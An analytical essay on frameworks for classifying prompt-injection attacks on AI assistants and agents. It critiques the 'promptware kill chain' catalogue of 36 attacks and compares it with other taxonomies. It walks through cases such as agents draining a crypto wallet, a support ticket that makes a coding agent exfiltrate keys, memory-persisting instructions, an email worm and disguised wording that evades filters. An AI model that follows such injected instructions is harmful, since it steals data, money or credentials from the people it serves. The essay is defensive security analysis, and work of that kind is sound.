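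Two cases show that the damage a prompt can do depends on which actions the application can take. In late 2023, a customer got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a vehicle for one dollar. The dealership lost nothing because the chatbot could only produce text. In November 2024, a participant's prompt got the AI agent Freysa, which controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to send them 13.19 ether, worth about $47,000. The previous 481 attempts had failed, but one success was enough because the agent could make the payment on its own. Brodt and colleagues list the money as stolen, but Freysa was a public contest that invited such attempts. The case shows that a prompt can make an agent with a wallet send money, but it is not evidence of a crime.

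A larger loss came in early 2025, when an attacker gained access to the dashboard of the trading agent AiXBT and used it to make the agent transfer about 55 ether, then worth roughly $105,000. This was mostly a conventional break-in. Because the commands came through the operator's own controls, better resistance to injected text would have made little difference.

An agent limited to giving financial information cannot transfer money, but a planted memory could make it recommend a bad investment, and the user might follow the advice. The claim that such an agent "cannot cause a financial impact" therefore goes too far. Tools and permissions limit only what the software does directly, so they do not prevent harm that occurs when people act on what it tells them.

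Data theft is the most common objective in Brodt and colleagues' catalogue. It needs no unusual permissions, since an assistant that reads private files and can send data out already meets most of the conditions that Willison calls the lethal trifecta. The model can also pick out the valuable items and encode them in a form that a company's filters don't recognise. An attacker who can send mail through the victim's assistant can also use the data to write phishing emails. These come from a genuine account, can imitate the victim's style and may refer to real correspondence, so the recipient has no reliable way to tell that they are false.

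Physical effects require a device that the assistant can operate, as in the smart-home versions of the calendar attack. Automation matters most in these cases, because a confirmation prompt on the phone could have let the user stop the windows from opening.

### Code execution and the second chain

Brodt and colleagues regard running the attacker's code as perhaps the most severe outcome. Many coding agents can use a terminal, so an injected prompt may get one to run any program that its user could run. The promptware chain records this as an action on objective, its last stage. For the attacker, it may be only the beginning. An attack on a coding agent could continue like this:

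1. The agent reads a malicious web page, and the page's instructions enter its context window.
2. The agent follows the instructions and downloads and runs a program. In the promptware chain, the attack is now complete.
3. The program installs itself so that it will survive a restart.
4. It contacts the attacker's server and waits for commands.
5. A human operator explores the company's network, collects passwords, moves to other machines and copies what they came for.

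The last three steps of Lockheed Martin's chain are installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The attack on Devin went as far as the fourth step. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that code execution can start a new kill chain in this way. In that case, their last stage has the fault that Engel found in the 2011 model, because the chain ends before most of the attacker's work is done.

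A single linear model would have to list several stages twice, once for the prompt and once for the malware, to cover the whole attack. ATT&CK can describe both parts, but its tactics are unordered, so it does not show which part led to the other. Two chains joined at the point where the code runs keep the order and mark where responsibility passes from the assistant's developers to the network's defenders.

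An attack that needs both chains fails if either one does, so antivirus software or a firewall that blocks unknown servers can stop it even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

This protection disappears if the attacker doesn't need malware. In AgentFlayer, Cursor's own tools were enough to find the credentials and send them out. Stolen credentials can also start a second chain without any code execution, because the attacker can use them to log in to the company's other systems as an employee would.

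## What the thirty-six catalogued attacks show

The February paper applies the promptware chain to 36 attacks from February 2023 to January 2026. Brodt and colleagues marked which of the seven stages each attack contained and concluded that attacks progressed in three years from two or three stages to "routinely encompassing four or more". Their counts show attacks with more stages after 2023, but the increase since 2024 is slight. Many of the marks also depend on debatable definitions, and researchers carried out almost all of the attacks as demonstrations.

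### The counts

The table gives the paper's counts for each period, with an average calculated from them.

| Period | Attacks | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | Average stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3.95 |
| Whole catalogue | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 3.8 |

No attack has more than five stages. Twenty-two have four or more, although the paper's abstract says "at least 21".

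A separate table in the paper lists the attacks one by one. Adding up its marks shows how often each stage occurs.

| Stage | Attacks | Share of the 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 36 | 100% |
| Privilege escalation | 33 | 92% |
| Reconnaissance | 1 | 3% |
| Persistence | 17 | 47% |
| Command and control | 2 | 6% |
| Lateral movement | 11 | 31% |
| Actions on objective | 36 | 100% |

These marks come to 136, which agrees with the counts by period:

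$$3\times 2 + 11\times 3 + 13\times 4 + 9\times 5 = 136$$

The paper's text slightly miscounts the attacks that show persistence. It reports six in 2024 and twelve later, 18 in all, but the other counts allow only five in 2024.

Every attack in the catalogue has an entry and an outcome, so each has at least two stages. The three attacks with only two stages are also the only ones without privilege escalation, so the other 33 have at least three. The remaining stages (reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, and lateral movement) appear 31 times in total, which is less than once per attack on average. A four-stage attack has an injection, a jailbreak, a harmful result and one of these remaining stages, usually persistence or lateral movement. A five-stage attack has two of them.

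The 36 attacks have modest structure for attacks that Brodt and colleagues compare to malware campaigns such as Stuxnet and NotPetya. Fourteen of them have no middle stage.

### Whether attacks have become longer

The average rose by about 1.3 stages between 2023 and the latest period. More than four-fifths of that rise, about 1.1 stages, came between 2023 and 2024, so it depends on a comparison with three early attacks. The average rose by only 0.2 from 2024 to the latest period. If the twelve attacks of 2024 had received two more marks in total, that year's average would have been 3.92, nearly equal to the latest period's.

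The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 (7 of 12) to 71% afterwards (15 of 21). This looks like a clearer trend, but chance could easily produce it. Suppose that an attack's length had nothing to do with its date. Of the 33 attacks since the start of 2024, 22 have four or more stages and 11 have fewer. The probability that twelve attacks picked at random from the 33 would include seven or fewer of the long ones is

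$$\sum_{k=1}^{7}\frac{\binom{22}{k}\binom{11}{12-k}}{\binom{33}{12}} \approx 0.35$$

A gap this large in the same direction would therefore appear by chance about one time in three. This check is rough because the catalogue is not a random sample, but it gives no reason to believe that attacks got longer after 2024.

The jump from 2023 to 2024 is larger, plausibly because the chatbots of 2023 had few tools and little memory, so an attacker had nowhere to persist and no other systems to move into. However, Kai Greshake's Black Hat slides from 2023 had already proposed both persistence and command and control, neither of which appears in the catalogue before 2024. If one of the three 2023 attacks had been marked for both, that year's average would have been 3.3 instead of 2.7.

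Brodt and colleagues also write that persistence and lateral movement are now "standard components of promptware campaigns". In the latest period, 12 of 21 attacks had persistence and 8 had lateral movement, so most still did not spread. The share with lateral movement grew from 25% in 2024 to 38%, but this count uses the broad definition of the term. If a stricter definition removed two of the eight attacks, the share would be 29%.

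The paper has stronger evidence that attacks can now do more. Early attacks changed a chatbot's answers. Later ones stole data, ran code, operated household devices and moved money, because they targeted phone assistants and coding tools with wider permissions. Disputes about how to define the stages do not affect this finding, because it does not depend on counting them.

### How the definitions affect the count

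The paper reports no measure of agreement between coders, so readers cannot tell whether another team would have marked the same stages. The table shows how much the headline figure depends on the two most doubtful definitions, those of privilege escalation and retrieval-dependent persistence, by counting the long attacks again under different rules.

| Counting rule | Attacks with four or more stages |
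|---|---|
| As published | 22 |
| Initial access and privilege escalation count as one stage | 9 |
| Retrieval-dependent persistence does not count | 17 |
| Both changes | 5 |

Merging initial access with privilege escalation causes the larger drop in the number of attacks with at least four stages, but much of that drop is mechanical. The merger removes one stage from 33 of the 36 attacks, so those that had exactly four now have three. The 13 attacks that no longer count as long are no simpler than before. Whether an attack has "four or more stages" depends on how it is divided up. The merger also makes the recent trend even flatter, with the share of attacks that have at least four stages becoming 25% in 2024 and 29% afterwards.

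Removing retrieval-dependent persistence is a substantive change. In nine of the 22 long attacks, the persistence mark means that the attacker's text sat in a mailbox, calendar or document store. Some of those texts, like EchoLeak's email, could take effect more than once, so a fair recount would probably still count them as persistent. The true number of long attacks under that rule is therefore between 17 and 22.

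The January and February versions of the paper, published less than a month apart, also differ on whether any attack completed the whole chain. In the January version's table, six of the seven attacks have an entry for every stage, which is the basis for its statement that several studies had demonstrated the complete chain. By February the chain had seven stages, and no attack completed it.

SpAIware is the exception in the January table, which lists remote control of ChatGPT for it but no spread to other systems. Yet that version's conclusion cites the SpAIware research among the attacks that follow the complete chain. The January text also describes SpAIware as fetching instructions from GitHub, but Rehberger's later ZombAI attack did that. The February version corrects this by treating ZombAI as a separate case.

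Agentic ProbLLMs, a demonstration that Rehberger presented in December 2025, has all five stages in the January version of the paper but only four in the February version. The January stages included retrieval-dependent persistence, on a web page that Claude Computer Use visited, and lateral movement through the model's permissions. Persistence is probably the stage that was removed, because in the February version any lasting foothold is treated as lying outside the prompt once an attacker can run code. Classifying the web page as persistent storage was doubtful anyway, since the page belonged to the attacker and Claude only had to visit it once.

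In their January coding, Brodt and colleagues gave ZombieAgent retrieval-dependent persistence, through an email the victim had received. This is hard to reconcile with the announcement from the security company Radware, in which ZombieAgent planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, making its persistence retrieval-independent. Correcting the coding would change the remedy but not the number of stages.

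IdentityMesh, from the security company Lasso, shows that the result can also depend on which part of a study the coder looks at. The January table records a malicious ticket that reached Slack and led to phishing. The January text cites the same Lasso post for the attack on the Comet browser, which began on GitHub and exposed private email. The two attacks have different entry points and outcomes, so a coder who gives each publication one row has to choose between them or blend them.

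### Who carried out the attacks

Brodt and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 36 attacks. Judging by their references, Johann Rehberger published 12 of them, and Ben Nassi, a co-author of the paper, worked on three more. Most of the rest come from security companies, which have their own reasons to publicise striking attacks.

Several of the cases also resemble each other. Rehberger's takeover of Claude Computer Use appears in 2024, and his December 2025 talk includes the same product again. He attacked Devin twice in 2025, once to run code and once to expose the machine's ports to the internet. He also transferred the SpAIware technique from ChatGPT to Windsurf, a code editor. These are legitimate separate findings for the companies that had to fix them, but for measuring a trend they are closer to repeated samples of one person's interests, particularly persistence and remote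 control.

Longer attacks are probably also more likely to be published. In 2023, it was news that a web page could mislead a chatbot. By 2025, a researcher who wanted a conference talk or a bug bounty had to show something more, such as a prompt that survived the session or copied itself. The catalogue would then show attacks getting longer even if the attacks people actually suffered had stayed the same. The paper cannot separate this effect from a real change in attackers' behaviour because it has almost no data on attackers.

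Money changed hands in the Freysa contest, but the organisers had invited people to try. One other entry may involve a real victim. In their reference list, Brodt and colleagues annotate a December 2024 Guardian article with the remark that hidden text "led to documented cryptocurrency theft", but the article's headline is about tests of ChatGPT's search tool. The paper calls its cases "incidents" and "campaigns", words that security analysts normally reserve for events affecting real organisations. More exactly, the catalogue records what skilled people have managed to do to commercial products, usually with their own accounts and data.

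The researchers' demonstrations in the catalogue show which stages are possible and have led vendors to patch real flaws, but they cannot show which stages criminals use.

### Injected prompts on public websites

Web scans offer a different kind of evidence, because they find text that people have published for models to read. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and got 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials that quote an injection to explain it. After checking, they had 12,075 injections on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to about 15,400.

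Most of these injections are not attacks in the ordinary sense. In the Common Crawl sample, the website's own operator had written 81% of them, often in technical headers that browsers don't display. In the full set, about 4,000 were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template was an instruction to the model to return random numbers. People were mainly copying one another, since 54 templates covered 95% of the cases.

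These injections cover only two or three stages of the promptware chain, again depending on the coding. They are placed in a page that a model may read, and they tell the model to drop its task and produce some other output. Khodayari and colleagues found a direct instruction to override the task in 99% of cases and jailbreak language in 43%. Brodt and colleagues count instruction override as privilege escalation, so by their rules nearly all of the injections would have three stages. Under a narrower definition that counts only jailbreak language, fewer than half would.

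That count describes what the text was meant to do. An injection on a page that no model has read has not completed initial access. Khodayari and colleagues therefore also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized pages containing the injections. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its markup, which shows that the instruction is in a comment or a header, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

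Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. Its researchers searched several editions of the same archive for stock phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses in AI-written answers, and pages that tried to trap AI visitors in an endless stream of text. A small number tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but these looked like experiments by individual website owners. The researchers did not see significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. The 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026 also comes from this study. Google gives it only as a percentage, and when the starting number is small, a few new websites can produce a rise of that size.

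Both scans probably undercount the more sophisticated attacks. They cover public pages, but an attacker who wants one company's files would send an email or a support ticket. They also start by searching for familiar phrases, as did the security company Forcepoint, whose findings appeared in the same week as Google's, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Such a search would have missed EchoLeak's email, which read like office correspondence. The promptware catalogue has the opposite bias, towards ingenious attacks.

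### Criminal use

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a case closer to crime. Unit 42 is the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and it uses data that the company's products collect from the web. The main example is a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The seller hid 24 injections in the page, all meant to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. They used invisible text, several layers of encoding and instructions in several languages. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of its kind.

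The next twelve examples are shorter. One page contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to an account through a payment service, and others had instructions to buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid plan or delete a database. A copy of a betting site included instructions for models to recommend it as the official one. Each attack has at most three stages: the hidden text, persuasion to get past a refusal, and the harm. None stores anything in a memory, spreads to another system or fetches further instructions.

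Unit 42 concludes that attackers are now "actively" weaponizing indirect prompt injection. The pages are evidence of intent and, in the case of the glasses, considerable effort, but not of success. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a prompt got past an advertisement checker in actual use. It ranks the severity of each example by what the attacker wanted because it can rarely see what happened next.

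One attack in 2026 did have a real victim: METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which had left an agent's dashboard exposed to the internet. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, an attacker found the dashboard, prompted the agent to reveal the key for its model provider, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the model credits consumed would have been worth about $600,000.

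In the promptware chain, this attack had two stages, direct injection and credential theft, or three if the attacker had to talk the agent out of a refusal. The three weeks of use do not count as persistence, because the attacker was using a stolen key and no longer needed the agent. The loss was still several times larger than those of Freysa and AiXBT. This case shows that the number of stages is a poor guide to the damage, though a single case proves little about what is typical.

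Longer criminal operations involving AI also took place in 2026, but the attackers used the models themselves. In a campaign that Google's investigators described, somebody with access to a company's cloud systems used a coding chatbot and a group of AI agents to scan for weaknesses and collect passwords. According to Biometric Update, the operation took less than six hours to plan, build and run, and it compromised thousands of credentials. Lockheed Martin's chain describes such a campaign well, but the promptware chain does not cover it because the agents followed their operator's instructions and nobody subverted the victim's own application.

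The same distinction applies to governments. Google reports that groups backed by North Korea, Iran, China and Russia used language models in late 2025 for technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages. In another Google report, attackers told a model it was a security expert so that it would help them look for flaws in routers. Google calls this a simple form of prompt injection, but it would not meet the definition of promptware because the attackers wanted the model's knowledge and did not exploit an application's permissions. Evidence of a state injecting prompts into somebody else's assistant is much harder to find, although such an operation would also be hard to detect from outside.

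Criminals may move to longer attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that they were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. Ready-made tools would let people without Rehberger's skills repeat what he has demonstrated, including persistence and remote control. Google also expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems are now more valuable targets and automation has made attacking them cheaper.

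## Other ways of dividing the same attacks

The promptware counts depend on how Brodt and colleagues divided attacks into stages, and other analysts have divided them differently. NVIDIA and Pillar Security have published kill chains with fewer stages. MITRE sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics with no required order. Two models from 2026 describe the injected text instead of stages.

### Three steps that an attack needs

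Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, reduced attacks on AI agents to three steps. Untrusted input enters the system. A component that attackers can manipulate, such as a language model, processes it. A tool then acts on the result. Lynch and Harang belong to the NVIDIA team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. They presented the steps at the Black Hat conference in August 2025 as an "AI Kill Chain" for planning defenses.

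All three steps are necessary, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. The same guarantee holds for the chain in Lockheed Martin's paper, but not for the promptware chain, which includes optional stages. The three-step chain, however, does not cover how an attack lasts or spreads.

The guarantee also depends on a broad meaning of "tool". Lynch and Harang count the page that displays a reply among the outputs an attacker can exploit, which covers EchoLeak, where the victim's browser sent out the data by loading an image. Even this broad meaning does not cover a chatbot that recommends a bad investment, because the chatbot has called no tool. The two advise developers to accept the risk of misinformation, have the application cite its sources and educate users.

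In the same month, Rehberger used the phrase "AI kill chain" in the title of a post about the coding agent Devin. An injected prompt got Devin to expose the machine's ports to the internet. The attack fits the three steps closely, since Devin reads untrusted content, follows it and runs a tool that opens a port. Brodt and colleagues assign the attack four stages. They class the bypass of a control as privilege escalation and the use of Devin's permissions as lateral movement. In the three-step chain, both are part of running the tool.

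### NVIDIA's chain and its loop

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* has five stages.

- **Recon:** the attacker finds out how outside data reaches the model, which tools and libraries the application uses, what it remembers and where its safeguards are.
- **Poison:** the attacker puts malicious input where the model will process it.
- **Hijack:** the model reads the input, and its output starts to serve the attacker.
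- **Persist:** the malicious input stays in the session history, the assistant's memory, a shared database or the agent's own plan.
- **Impact:** the output triggers an action outside the model, such as a payment or a message.

A branch called "iterate/pivot" leads back from a successful hijack to further poisoning.

The promptware chain counts an unread malicious email as persistent before initial access is complete. NVIDIA's chain avoids this problem by separating the poison stage from the hijack stage. An unread email has only reached the poison stage. Persistence comes after the hijack, so it describes an attack that can act again.

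NVIDIA's kill chain has no separate stage for jailbreaking, because its hijack stage covers any way of making the model serve the attacker. An analyst classifying EchoLeak with it therefore does not record a privilege escalation stage. But the chain does not distinguish a model that mistakes an attacker's instruction for its user's from one that is jailbroken.

The poison stage also covers more than promptware. It includes tampering with training data and using stickers or symbols to mislead a self-driving car's vision system. Brodt and colleagues limit promptware to input that manipulates a model while it is running, which excludes tampered training data.

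NVIDIA gives the invented example of an application that uses a collection of documents to answer questions. During recon, the attacker learns that the collection includes both confidential files and comments from a public forum. The attacker then tests the application and finds that it does not remove invisible characters and that its web page may allow data to leak. The attacker hides instructions in a forum post, which the application adds to its database. When another user asks about the same topic, the model reads the post and encodes related documents into its answer. The user's browser displays the answer and sends the documents to the attacker's server.

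The last two events show why NVIDIA separates hijack from impact. The model had already done what the attacker wanted, but the data did not leave the application until the browser loaded the answer. The promptware kill chain puts both events in a single stage, actions on objective.

NVIDIA's loop represents repetition better than a linear chain does. After one hijack, the attacker can poison more data sources, replace the agent's goals or have the agent fetch new instructions on every pass. NVIDIA treats lateral movement and command and control as two uses of the same loop. In ZombAI, ChatGPT read and followed new malicious input from each numbered GitHub issue, so each issue would count as another pass. In the promptware chain, command and control is one stage, however many instructions the attacker sends.

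Drawing the attack as a loop also shows how it can outlast the text that started it. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested saved new copies of a poisoned memory, so deleting the original note may not end the attack, although it would in a linear model.

Lynch and Harang explain which applications contain such loops by sorting them into levels of autonomy. A level 1 agent makes a fixed series of calls, so its developer knows the whole flow of data in advance. At level 2 the path depends on the input, but it never returns to an earlier point. A level 3 agent can go round in cycles, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. For example, an agent that chooses one of five tools at each of ten steps could follow

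$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

different paths, far too many for a developer to review one by one.

NVIDIA's document application is at level 1, where the company says the iterate/pivot branch does not apply. That is true within a single application, but a loop can also run between applications. The assistant that Cohen and colleagues built for Morris II made a fixed series of calls, retrieving some emails and writing one. The worm still looped, because each assistant's output reached the next mailbox. A developer who ignores this branch because an application is simple could therefore miss a worm.

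The loop's main weakness is that it groups unlike things. For example, blocking unknown websites may end command and control but will not stop a prompt that spreads by email.

### Pillar Security's compressed chain

Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* starts from Lockheed Martin's seven stages and argues that attacks on AI systems compress them. An attacker can combine reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery in one piece of content, such as a web page, and exploitation begins as soon as the model processes it. Command-and-control and lateral movement happen as the agent makes successive tool calls.

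Pillar counts four steps but lists only three. The fourth is presumably impact. Initial access exposes the model to untrusted content. In execution, the model processes that content and behaves in a way its developers did not intend. The third step, "hijack flow and technique cascade", is a series of tool calls that leads to the harm. Pillar says most of the attacks it has conducted follow this template, but gives no figures.

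Pillar's example is an AI coding assistant whose user opens a GitHub issue containing an injected prompt. The assistant calls one tool to fetch the issue and another to read a local file of passwords and keys, without asking for approval. It then encodes the secrets and misuses a tool for fetching web pages to send them out in a request to the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses. An investigator with the assistant's log could match each of Pillar's steps to a recorded call.

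The argument about lateral movement holds for attacks like this one and the Zoom attack, in which one assistant used several tools, but not for worms. Each copy of Morris II remains in another person's mailbox after the first assistant has finished.

It also fails for persistent command and control. In ZombAI, the attacker kept control through a saved memory. An investigator who looked only at the tool calls in one session would see a single visit to GitHub and might not look for that memory.

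In its claim about the early stages, Pillar confuses the delivered attack with the work needed to prepare it. EchoLeak reached Copilot as one email, but the researchers first had to learn how Microsoft's classifier, link filter and list of approved domains worked. Exploitation is not always immediate either, since the Gemini attack did not trigger until the user typed "thanks".

A model that forwards invoices at a stranger's request is following instructions, as its developers trained it to do. Pillar's comparison of execution to a buffer overflow, in which unexpected input puts a program into an undefined state, is therefore misleading. A developer who looked only for strange behaviour might miss the attack.

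### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, MITRE's knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, uses tactics and techniques in the same way as ATT&CK, with no fixed order. It can therefore describe an attack that skips reconnaissance or persists in two places.

Pillar uses codes from both MITRE frameworks for its GitHub example. It labels reading the secrets as credential access and extracting them as exfiltration. It labels the final impact as resource hijacking, which is a poor fit. In ATT&CK, that technique means using a victim's computing resources, for instance to mine cryptocurrency, whereas this attack stole secrets. Standard labels make incidents easier to compare only if analysts apply them consistently.

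Damianakis and Psounis, who used the August 2026 release of ATLAS, cite two of its case studies on injected prompts. The first covers the theft of data from private Slack channels through Slack AI, which the security company PromptArmor disclosed in August 2024. MITRE added that case study to ATLAS in November 2025. The second covers the security company HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw, an AI assistant, on 3 February 2026. MITRE created that case study on 6 February and published its own investigation of OpenClaw on 9 February.

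ATLAS numbers these case studies 35 and 51, which suggests that MITRE added about 16 in three months. The OpenClaw study's title describes the attack as command and control through prompt injection. Brodt and colleagues found only two cases of promptware-native command and control up to January 2026, so this attack may be a third.

According to Damianakis and Psounis, ATLAS mixes several kinds of category, including how the text arrives, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording. This breadth suits a catalogue that must cover every kind of incident. But two labels may describe different aspects of the same act, so the number of labels would be an even worse measure of an attack's complexity than the number of stages.

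### The parts of an injected prompt

McHugh (2026) begins *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* by criticizing how analysts record these attacks. An exploit developer asked to describe a buffer overflow lists its parts, but describes a prompt injection by quoting its text. Two attacks that work in the same way may then look unrelated because they share no words. McHugh works for Preamble, which reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, before Willison named it.

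The model has seven components. Five are parts of the prompt, and the other two, the delivery vector and the return channel, are outside it. The table lists them beside the promptware stages, following McHugh's comparison.

| Component | What it covers | Related promptware stages |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vector | Whether the text arrives directly from the user or indirectly in other content | Initial access |
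| Carrier | The ordinary-looking content around the instructions | Initial access |
| Concealment | Whatever hides or disguises the instructions | Initial access |
| Context-break | Words or symbols that make the previous task seem finished | None |
| Privilege escalation | A way past a refusal, or the misuse of access the application already has | Privilege escalation |
| Payload | What the attacker wants the model to do | Reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, actions on objective |
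| Return channel | How the results reach the attacker | Command and control, actions on objective |

McHugh divides the promptware chain's first stage into three components, while five of the promptware stages are different uses of one component, the payload. The component model is therefore better for examining how an email got past its readers, and the promptware chain for following what happened afterwards.

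McHugh's version of privilege escalation has two categories, which settles a dispute about the promptware stage of that name. "Alignment bypass" overcomes a refusal, and "capability abuse" turns the application's existing access against its user. An analyst can record either, both or neither. EchoLeak is mainly capability abuse, so the analyst does not have to describe Copilot's retrieval of an email as a jailbreak.

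The distinction is still hard to apply. McHugh lists delayed tool invocation, the technique used in the Gemini attack, under alignment bypass, although it got the attacker past a limit in the software rather than a refusal by the model.

The promptware chain has no separate stage for the context-break. This is the part of the text that ends the trusted task, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or a fake end-of-document marker. Instruction override accounts for ten of the 33 privilege escalation marks in the promptware catalogue, but under McHugh's rules the override itself would be a context-break. An attack that uses one might still involve capability abuse, as SpAIware does in McHugh's coding.

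McHugh also separates an attacker's intent from the wording. Prompts that ask for a customer's record in different words get the same label if they target the same tool for the same purpose. One prompt can have several intents, such as listing the available tools and then reading a file. The analyst records these in order, so the description of the payload still includes some sequence. Persistence has its own entry, separate from delivery, because an email that arrives once can remain for months.

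The component model can describe a failed attack in full, whereas a kill chain would show only that the attack stopped early. In June 2025 somebody uploaded a prototype malicious program to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The program contained instructions for any AI system analysing it to report that it was harmless. The security company Check Point found that the instructions did not work on the models it tested. McHugh's record preserves the attack's design, including the program as carrier, a false verdict as the intent and no return channel, since the attacker needed nothing sent back. An analyst could use that record to recognise a better version later.

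McHugh has not yet measured whether different analysts would choose the same labels, and acknowledges that they may disagree about the boundaries between intents. McHugh cites another team's finding that a taxonomy of jailbreaks raised GPT-5's detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%. This supports using structured labels in general, but McHugh acknowledges that it does not validate these seven labels.

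### How the wording works on the model

PIAtlas, an October 2026 taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, is narrower still, classifying only how an injected instruction is worded and structured. They hold the attacker's request constant and sort the other features of the text that could make a model comply into six classes, subdivided into 34 techniques.

- **Instruction manipulation** changes the instruction itself, for instance by cancelling earlier ones.
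- **Structural spoofing** makes text look as if it came from a trusted source, such as the system prompt.
- **Obfuscation** encodes, translates or rewords the instruction.
- **Social engineering** gives the model a reason to comply, such as a claim of authority.
- **Scenario framing** places the request in a role, a game or a fictional world.
- **Output coercion** restricts the form of the answer, for example by forbidding a refusal.

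Most promptware stages lie outside this scheme. Damianakis and Psounis exclude delivery, so they count persistence in memory and spread between agents only as new routes for familiar wording. They also exclude the attacker's goal, which leaves out the actions-on-objective stage. Their classes subdivide initial access and privilege escalation, which the promptware chain covers in little detail. They report that the promptware chain does not mention structural spoofing.

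That omission matters because attackers who face a live defense often use what was left out. Damianakis and Psounis compared 4,663 attack templates from 13 public benchmarks with 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people kept revising their attacks against a defended email assistant. The table gives the share of templates in each class, and a template can belong to more than one class.

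| Class | Public benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Structural spoofing | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| Obfuscation | 5.4% | 68.7% |
| Social engineering | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| Scenario framing | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Output coercion | 8.4% | 11.8% |

Instruction manipulation is nearly universal partly by definition, because the class includes any plain command that fits no other. The large difference is in obfuscation, which was almost 13 times as common in the competition. Several benchmarks for agent defenses cover only two to four of the six classes, so a defense could score well on them without being tested on an encoded instruction.

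Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels, and the paper's first author checked 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. The two largely agreed about the classes. Correcting for their disagreements lowers obfuscation in the competition to 63.2% and social engineering to 59.3%, but the pattern remains. However, the comparison includes only one competition, which was about email, and attackers of coding agents may prefer other methods.

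PIAtlas explains less about real incidents. Damianakis and Psounis coded 13 publicly disclosed attacks, and none used more than three of its classes. They concede that many of the attacks worked because of how they were delivered. EchoLeak, for example, counts as instruction manipulation and social engineering, but the taxonomy doesn't cover its repeated sections, link format or route through Microsoft Teams.

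### AgentFlayer under each model

AgentFlayer, the attack in which a support ticket got Cursor to steal a programmer's keys, shows how much the models differ. The promptware column uses Brodt and colleagues' coding where available, and the other columns show the result of applying each model's rules to the same events.

| Event | Promptware | NVIDIA | Pillar | ATLAS | Component model | PIAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
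| The attacker learns that tickets reach programmers | None | Recon | None | Reconnaissance | None | None |
| The attacker sends a ticket | Initial access | Poison | Initial access | Initial access | Delivery vector and carrier | None |
| Software copies it into Jira | Lateral movement | Poison | Initial access | Initial access | Delivery vector | None |
| Cursor reads and follows it | Initial access ends | Hijack | Execution | Execution | Capability abuse | Instruction manipulation |
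| The text calls the keys "apples" | Privilege escalation | Hijack | Execution | Evasion | Concealment | Obfuscation |
| Cursor searches for the keys | Actions on objective | Hijack | Tool cascade | Credential access | Payload | None |
| Cursor sends them out | Actions on objective | Impact | Impact | Exfiltration | Return channel | None |
| The ticket remains and could act again | Persistence | Persist | None | Persistence | Persistence entry | None |

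The models with stages or tactics share an outline in which text gets in, the language model acts on it, and the keys are sent out. They differ most in how they classify the word "apples". Brodt and colleagues treat it as a way past a refusal. The component model and PIAtlas class it as disguise, which is closer to what the attacker wrote. Another analyst could reasonably add alignment bypass, or count the wording as an indirect instruction instead of obfuscation.

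The other clear difference is in how the models classify the copying of the ticket into Jira. It counts as lateral movement only in the promptware chain, and is grouped with the attacker's entry in the other models that include it.

Two conditions of the attack have no row because none of the models has a stage or label for them. The programmer had to ask Cursor about the open tickets, and auto-run mode had to be on for Cursor to act without approval. A company can turn off auto-run, so an incident report built only from these labels would leave out one of the simplest remedies.

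The models are useful for different questions. A developer needs only Lynch and Harang's three steps to decide whether an application is open to attack. The promptware chain is more useful for working out how far an attack could go once it is inside, and NVIDIA's loop for working out whether the attack could sustain itself. Pillar's cascade suits an investigator reconstructing events from a log of tool calls.

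ATLAS is the best choice for comparing an incident with others or sharing it with a security team that already uses ATT&CK. McHugh's components help an analyst decide whether two differently worded attacks use the same technique. PIAtlas helps testers of a defense judge whether they included enough kinds of wording for a good score to be meaningful.

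## Where the stages suggest placing defenses

Brodt and colleagues argue that nobody can fix prompt injection in current language models. The main practical lesson they draw from the kill chain is that developers should assume an injection will succeed and break the chain later, by limiting jailbreaks, constraining reconnaissance, preventing persistence, disrupting command and control, and restricting what the agent may do. The email assistant's developer should therefore expect the model to sometimes follow the stranger's paragraph about the invoices, and design the application to limit the harm when it does.

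The assumption is reasonable, since adaptive attackers have beaten most of the published defenses they targeted. It is less clear which later stage to defend, because attacks can skip most of them.

### The defenses listed for each stage

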